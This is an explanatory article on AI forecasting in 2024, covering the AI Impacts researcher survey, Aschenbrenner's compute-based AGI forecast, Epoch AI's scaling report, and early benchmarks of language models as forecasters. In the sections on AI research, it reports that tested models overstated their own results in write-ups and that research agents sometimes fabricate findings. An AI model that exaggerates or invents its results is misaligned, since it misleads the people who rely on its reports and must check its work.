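# AI forecasting in 2024: from the survey of AI researchers to OpenAI's o3

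## The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, ideally expressed as a probability for each year. At the start of 2024, the leading publicly available model was GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released in March 2023. It could write essays and short programs but could not reliably complete longer tasks, and forecasters disagreed widely about how soon its successors would do better.

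Some forecasters polled experts. Others extrapolated trends in training compute or benchmark scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Still others wrote scenarios, which are dated accounts of how the coming years might go, detailed enough for readers to check later.

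The largest poll came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Grace, Stewart and colleagues sent out the questionnaire in October 2023 and posted the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, under the same title, in October 2025.

### How the survey worked

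The team looked for people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR, all leading venues. They found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of the people contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied. Two earlier rounds, in 2016 and 2022, had used almost the same questions, though the 2022 round drew only 738 people, all from NeurIPS and ICML.

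Each respondent saw a random part of the questionnaire, with randomly chosen wording. For the timing questions, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely ("fixed probabilities"). The other half estimated the probability of the event within 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 or 50 years ("fixed years").

Two questions were about AI that outperforms people at everything. Most respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group was asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. In both cases respondents had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The team had 1,714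 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

Every answer consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three pairs. This is a smooth curve, fixed by two parameters, that climbs from 0% at the time of the survey towards 100%. They then averaged the curves year by year. If F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) are the probabilities that n respondents give to the event by year t, the aggregate is

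F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

That date need not be anyone's own estimate. Take two invented respondents, both answering in 2023:

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2027 | 2033 | 2043 |
| Ben | 2043 | 2073 | 2123 |

Ana's curve gives a 90% chance that the event will have happened by 2043, and Ben's gives 10%. The aggregate forecast averages the two to 50%, although neither of them believes the chance is close to that.

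*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the individual answers for AI Impacts, found that the probabilities respondents gave for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty. An average that passes 50% a few years later therefore reflects a split between two groups of respondents.

### What the researchers expected

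| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The year by which surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. That was still twenty years later than the date Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested later in 2024 for AI able to do roughly all cognitive work.

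Respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Of the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, for an average shift of one year. But 15 of the 18 tasks also forecast in 2016 now had later dates than they did then. The forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher moved 25 years earlier, by AI Impacts' count.

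68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. But the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. Respondents also got one of three more direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Across all four questions, the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%.

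### How far the numbers can be trusted

The gap of about 70 years between the forecasts for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) is hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation at nearly the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wrote that the contrast "makes no sense". He thought 2047 was late but within reason, and proposed treating 2116 as meaningless except for comparison with other years' answers to the same wording. He also asked whether respondents expected machines to outdo people at everything, including AI research, and the world to carry on much as before for two more generations.

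Different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, so no respondent gave both 2047 and 2116, and probably nobody expected exactly that combination. Because the groups were random, the gap shows how much the wording changed the answers. It doesn't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves, but it does make the forecast less reliable, since a group's answer should not depend on which of two near-synonyms it is given.

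Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made respondents think of jobs that are hard to automate. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or have answered about what society would adopt rather than what is feasible.

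Adamczewski pools the answers to the two questions and uses the median respondent's probability in each year instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that HLMI dates had circulated far more widely than FAOL dates, so readers mostly saw the earlier half of the result. His pooled date is not obviously better. If one group misread its question, pooling includes that error in the result, and Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence in pooling and very little in using medians. His advice to quote a range instead of one year seems sound whichever method one prefers, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

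The wording of the timing question also affects forecasts of the same event. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the number of years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 34. The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates show a similar gap, so curve-fitting did not create it. The median respondent in the first group put the 50% point 20 years away, and the median respondent in the second gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines an answer near 2040 with one near 2057.

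The shift since 2022 is better supported than the date itself, because both rounds used both forms. Even the group that gave the later date put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. The wider choice of venues does not explain the change either, since respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave nearly the same HLMI date as the rest.

The extinction answers have a similar weakness. One of the three direct questions asked about extinction or disempowerment through human *inability to control* AI. That is a narrower event than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, yet it drew the higher answers:

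| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Mowshowitz suspected the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. He added that the jump from 5% to 10% looks bigger than it is. Hardly anyone answers 7% because people prefer round numbers, so the median jumps to 10% once slightly more than half the answers are at least that high. He put the "real" median closer to 8%.

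Here too the three groups were separate. A comparison with the general question is more informative because everyone answered it. Its mean for extremely bad outcomes of every kind was 9%, well below the means for extinction or disempowerment alone. The format may partly explain the gap. On the general question, people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, while on the direct questions they gave a probability for a single very bad outcome.

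Critics have also worried that people alarmed about AI were more likely to be among the 15% who replied, which would make the risk figures too high. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answered that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a mailing of this size. Her best evidence is that the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the same as among all respondents. Alarmed volunteers therefore cannot account for the overall median.

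They could still affect the upper part of the distribution. Of those who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal, 71% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell from the data whether thinking about the risk raises people's estimates or worried people think about it more.

For the timing forecasts, the survey team used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) eleven years earlier than the others, so a fuller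 sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date. Citation counts made no significant difference to the HLMI forecast. These effects are small compared with the 17-year difference between forecasts that came from changing the form of the question.

Grace defends the forecasts without claiming that they are reliable. She argues that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that the replies disproved a common belief that nobody working in AI is worried about it.

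### The forecasts in December 2026

Three years on, some of the task forecasts can be compared with events. Grace and colleagues give exact figures for the six tasks that respondents placed more than ten years away:

| Task | Years from 2023 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
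| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

The last date was odd from the start, since it falls three years after the date for machines that do *every* task better than people. It was also far too late. The questionnaire gave as examples the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each, and one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026.

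A result from the following month more plainly meets the survey's requirement of a solution "without more input from humans". An unreleased Anthropic model found a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that December by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the company's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The aggregate forecast's 50% date of 2050 was 24 years too late, though it did leave a small chance of success by 2026.

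The task of proving publishable theorems is harder to score, because it required AI to do so routinely and to come up with the theorems too. AI now does the proving routinely. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, the user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. But mathematicians had already posed these problems, so the results are weaker evidence about whether AI can choose worthwhile theorems itself.

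Respondents came closer on software. They gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that handles payments from scratch, without help. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Anthropic's Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That was a different task, and a supervised one, but it was much larger than building a payment site, so the 2028 forecast looks safe and may have been too cautious.

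The respondents' caution has held up best on machine-learning research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had first worked on the questions rejected both results. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and that they overstated their results in their write-ups (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither test used the survey's standard, a paper good enough for a leading conference, but both suggest that AI is worse at research judgement than at programming.

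Respondents also got the order wrong. They expected AI to write a novel fit for the *New York Times* best-seller list by about 2030, at least fifteen years before it could do either of the mathematical tasks, but AI solved the open problems before 2030.

The forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 has a year left. HLMI includes surgery and house wiring as well as mathematics, so success with proofs and programs is not enough to meet the definition. If HLMI does not arrive by 2027, that would not count against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. A newer round of the survey would show how far researchers have revised their dates. Grace wrote in October 2025 that she had run one in 2024 and that results were "coming soon", but in May 2026 that post was still the latest on the AI Impacts blog, which had no results from the 2024 round.

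## Forecasts from computing power: Situational Awareness and Epoch AI's report

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI systems to follow human intentions even when they are much smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he called AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He was also raising an investment fund based on that thesis.

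The survey's respondents had given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Aschenbrenner instead measured how fast the inputs to AI training had grown, assumed they would keep growing at about the same rate, and looked at how much AI had improved the last time they grew by as much.

### Counting the orders of magnitude

In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he counts in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is about a factor of three. Training compute had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies spent more and bought more specialized chips. Better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given result, also by about 0.5 OOM a year. The best data on algorithms came from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI had estimated a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty.

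Multiplying the two gains gives the growth in effective compute, so their OOMs add:

log₁₀(growth in effective compute) = log₁₀(growth in training compute) + log₁₀(gain from algorithms)

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

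Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months (about 130,000 minutes) to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute. Aschenbrenner's best guess is somewhat higher than the trends alone would give, since two trends of 0.5 OOM a year each add up to only 4 OOMs in four years. The total reaches 5 if companies build the largest cluster he thought plausible, or if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training.

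Aschenbrenner judged that models had advanced from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He thought another advance of that size would probably make them more capable than PhDs and other experts.

He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. He estimated that step-by-step reasoning could help on mathematics problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems unaided and 14–23% inside Devin, a program that organized its work. The evaluation group METR had measured a rise from 5% to nearly 40% on its own tasks with the same underlying GPT-4 model.

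Another gain would come from test-time compute, the computation a model spends working on an answer after its training is finished. In mid-2024 models could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and worked out what longer reasoning would be equivalent to:

| Tokens of reasoning | Equivalent human working time | Increase over mid-2024 |
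|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

To convert this into training compute, he used a 2021 result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace about 1 OOM of training. At that rate, 4 OOMs of test-time compute would replace about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Hex always has a clear winner, so the conversion is little more than a guess for open-ended work. But he was right that test-time compute could substitute for training compute, and OpenAI put the idea into practice with o1 three months later.

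Aschenbrenner used AGI to mean a system that "could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". He expected such systems to be able to do basically every job that people can do remotely, while robotics might take longer. HLMI also includes physical tasks, so the difference in definitions explains some of the twenty-year gap between 2027 and 2047. He singled out AI research because he thought millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

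Aschenbrenner gave no probability for these predictions. He wrote that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", but also that the error bars were large and progress could stall. In an addendum, he argued that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. He expected over 10 orders of magnitude of growth in the 2020s, followed by a much slower period, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending once a single cluster costs a trillion dollars. On this view, AGI is most likely to arrive around the end of the decade, and if it doesn't, it may be a long way off.

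### Clusters, power and revenue

A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, has the figures that are easiest to check. Aschenbrenner extended the 0.5 OOM trend to the largest training clusters, measured in H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then standard for AI:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| About 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
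| About 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| About 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| About 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The 2030 cluster would need 100 GW, more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tightest constraint but thought natural gas could supply it. About 1,200 new wells would provide enough gas for the cluster, though building the generators would be harder. He estimated worldwide AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2026, and thought it could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027.

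Revenue would have to justify the spending. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. Aschenbrenner projected that, if this pace continued, revenue would reach about $10 billion by early 2025, and a big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. He called this a very naive extrapolation.

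### The objections

The forecast will come true only if the inputs keep growing, ability keeps rising with them, and the next jump is big enough to reach AGI.

Aschenbrenner himself named a shortage of text as the main threat to the inputs. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on over 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large copy of the web, held only about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 repetitions. He saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall, but guessed that laboratories would find a way round the problem, perhaps by having models generate their own training data, as the program AlphaGo had done when it became superhuman at Go by playing against itself.

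In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) described this as faith that researchers would find a solution. He argued that experts never write down much of what they know, and that nobody knows how to generate artificial data that represents the real world. He also pointed out that Aschenbrenner cites a talk on AlphaGo in which the speaker warned that most tasks, unlike Go, have no clear measure of success. This last point has held up best. Developers partly got around the data shortage by training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, but this method is harder to apply when results are hard to check.

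The evidence that ability rises with inputs came largely from benchmarks. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best score rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024. The benchmark's creators had thought progress would probably need new algorithms. Kannegieter answered that language models match patterns and cannot reason. GPT-4 got under 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model scored 43% in July 2024, while people averaged 84%.

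Models have since become far better at tests of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Aschenbrenner had also predicted that "the next generation or two" of models would beat GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. Claude 3 Opus then scored about 60% and specialists about 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has since scored 94.3%, according to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

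Kannegieter's narrower claim, that scale alone would not be enough, looks better supported. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the top score on its capabilities index rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Much of the recent gain therefore seems to have come from what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, the part of his argument he found hardest to quantify. This doesn't refute him, because he had counted on unhobbling, but it does mean that a count of OOMs is a poor guide to how capable the next model will be.

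The claim that the next jump would reach AGI depends on the comparison with schoolchildren, which is the weakest part of the argument. Kannegieter wrote that high-school students can learn to drive, and that nobody expects them to invent court cases for a legal brief. The comparison also leaves out preschoolers' ability to learn whatever skills they turn out to need, which lets some of them become AI researchers over twenty years. GPT-2 had no such ability, so extrapolating from GPT-2 to an automated scientist means assuming that the ability will appear along the way.

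Aschenbrenner conceded that the comparison was highly imperfect, but blamed most of GPT-4's failures on hobbling. That defence could excuse almost any failure, though he did name specific hobbles that can be checked: models had no long-term memory, could not use a computer, mostly did not think before answering, and could not work independently on a project for days. By late 2026 models could do much of what he said was missing, including using computers and finishing tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

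### Epoch AI's report on scaling to 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a report on a single input, training compute. It had been growing about fourfold a year, and the researchers examined whether it was technically possible for that to continue through 2030. They estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
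|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | n/a | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

The supply of chips depends mainly on advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and on the output of high-bandwidth memory. The data estimate includes images, video and audio, which could triple the amount available, but excludes AI-generated data. Latency limits training because a model learns from its examples in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to process. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from each one.

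Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, about the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2. Power would probably be the first factor to limit the size of training runs, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4×10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that took 27 MW. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP needs 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected three savings. Chips would do four times as much work per watt, a switch to less precise arithmetic would double that, and the run would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

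27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 GW

The report projects that US data center power capacity will grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with other uses taking 60 GW. Of the 30 GW left for AI, the largest company might control a third and put 80% of its share into one training run. That comes to about 8 GW, which is only just enough for the run the report projects. If runs did not get longer, it would need 17 GW. The assumption that runs will last three times as long seems reasonable, though. Llama 3.1 trained for 72 days, and three times that is about seven months. Epoch AI's later work on the longest training runs suggests that developers have economic reasons to stop at about nine months.

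Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2030 also has 4 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4's, so both forecasts are for about the same amount of compute. But he expected it to draw 100 GW, about seventeen times Epoch AI's estimate. He assumed about 1 kW per H100-equivalent throughout, with little improvement in efficiency, and did not consider longer training runs. Without the 24-fold reduction in power it expected from greater efficiency and longer runs, Epoch AI's estimate would be 135 GW.

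A training run of this size would require companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and the report mostly doesn't address whether they would be willing to. It also doesn't claim that such a run would produce AGI.

### How the inputs have grown

Epoch AI's records of the largest data centers follow Aschenbrenner's line closely:

| | Aschenbrenner's trend | Largest known site |
|---|---|---|
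| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 (Colossus 1, September) |
| Mid-2025 | About 300,000 (interpolated) | 300,000 (New Carlisle, June) |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1.5 million (Colossus 2, November) |

The match makes his forecast look slightly more accurate than it is, because his figures are for training clusters, and a data center may also serve customers or have several tenants. Known plans also fall below his trend in later years. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, while he projected 10 million for about 2028.

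Power has grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the largest site's power at ten months, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year, while computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The largest sites now draw nearly 1 GW. If power kept doubling every ten months, one site would reach the 6 GW in Epoch AI's forecast in early 2029 and about 28 GW by late 2030, so Aschenbrenner's forecast of 100 GW looks much too high.

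Training compute is harder to track because developers rarely publish it. Aschenbrenner's trend implied a training run of about 2×10²⁶ FLOP two years after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used more than twice that and GPT-4.5 about a third of it. Epoch's dashboard puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020, but the largest known run is still Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Compute would have to grow 400-fold from there, or about threefold a year, to reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

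That is less than the fourfold rate the 2024 report considered, but it may not be easy to achieve. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. But Epoch AI points out that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

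Companies' AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, about twice Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026. But in June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth therefore depends more on outside money, though an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic in August suggested that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

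Revenue passed the first milestone on time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the company's annualized AI revenue at $13 billion in January 2025. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) gives the best figure for mid-2026, a combined $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Aschenbrenner had expected one technology giant to earn that much alone. The larger of the two companies must have had at least half of it, so his forecast was off by at most one doubling, which takes six months on his trend.

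He wrongly expected open models to have "a much harder time competing" as laboratories stopped publishing their methods. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

### Whether AI can do AI research

Aschenbrenner's main test for AGI is whether it can automate AI research, and his forecast for it runs to the end of 2027. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take skilled people. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, traces the time horizon from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of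 up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

In Aschenbrenner's table of test-time compute, 27 hours falls between the entries for half a workday and a workweek. At METR's rate of doubling, models would pass a 40-hour week within about two months and reach about two months of full-time work by the end of 2027. But a model that fails half the time on tasks of a given length is not yet dependable enough to do a colleague's work, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

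AI models do much worse on open-ended research. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method that matched one developed by humans. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method. The test covered only one problem, and many working researchers would also fail to invent a new training method.

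The models exaggerate their own results, which may be the more serious problem. Kannegieter had warned that a research agent that sometimes fabricates findings, and then builds on them, would soon be useless. Today's agents are useful, but people still have to check their conclusions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents now make progress, from the broader work of research.

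Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30% chance that a crossing would be reported by late 2027.

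## Language models as forecasters: the first benchmarks and the Metaculus tournaments

The surveyed researchers, Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI made forecasts about AI. In 2024 other researchers tested whether AI could itself forecast elections, prices, the weather and wars.

### The problem with past events

The quickest way to test a model is to ask about events whose outcomes researchers already know, since a test on future events can take months or years. But the model's training data may include those outcomes, in which case the test measures recall rather than forecasting. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't help, because models can't reliably identify which information comes from after that date.

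Researchers can instead use questions that opened after the model's training data ends. But most forecasting systems also search the news, and date filters let some later information through. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-limited search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of January 6, 2021, so its appearance in the results was a clue to those events.

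The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a company closes in 2024 and researchers later write test questions from 2025 news reports, few questions will mention that company because few reports will. A model that assumes every company in the test survived will look more accurate than it would have in 2024, when forecasters could reasonably have asked about the company that closed.

### The first studies

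*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, February 2024) tested a system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. All the questions had opened after the models' training data ended. One model wrote search queries, another filtered and summarized the resulting articles, and several then gave probabilities, which the system averaged after trimming the extremes. One of the forecasting models had extra training on answers that had beaten the human crowd on older questions.

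The researchers simulated forecasts on up to five dates while each question was open. They spaced the dates using the question's official closing date, not the date the answer became known. A question such as "Will the rocket launch by May?" ends early only if the rocket launches, so dates based on when the question actually ended would have revealed the answer.

They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

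| | System | Human crowd | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| Same, early in the question's life, with at least five relevant articles | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

The best model without search scored 0.208, so the full system closed about half the gap between that model and the crowd. It beat the crowd only on questions where the crowd was unsure. On those questions, both scored little better than a coin toss, and the system's lead was small compared with the standard errors. The average of the system's forecast and the crowd's was more accurate than either alone, which may be the more useful result.

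In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues avoided leakage by using live questions. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they put 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus to twelve language models. They asked each model each question three times, within 48 hours of its opening, and compared the models' median forecast with that of the tournament's 925 human forecasters. The two did not differ significantly in accuracy, but 31 questions are too few to detect any but a large difference. The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast well above 50%, although the outcomes were split almost evenly between yes and no.

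The results also depend on which human forecasts the models are compared with. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that a crowd of models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market (lower is better). The paper argues that this fits the earlier result, because Schoenegger and colleagues compared models with volunteers who, like the models, made one-off forecasts. Traders in a market, by contrast, learn from one another's bets.

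### ForecastBench

In September 2024, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark made up only of questions about future events. It releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, while others, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from templates applied to data series.

To set a human baseline, the team gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments.

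| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd forecast on market questions | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown it | 0.136 |

The best model was therefore about as good as the public only when it had human help. That help was a bigger advantage than it looks, because the benchmark scored market questions that were still open against the crowd's latest forecast. A model could do well on those questions by staying close to the crowd forecast it had seen.

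Karger and colleagues also extrapolated from training compute, as Aschenbrenner had. They estimated that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5×10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's later estimate of Grok 4's training compute. But their 95% interval ran from about 10²⁶ to 9×10²⁸ FLOP, which was wide enough to be consistent with almost any result over the next few years.

### A "superhuman" bot and a live test

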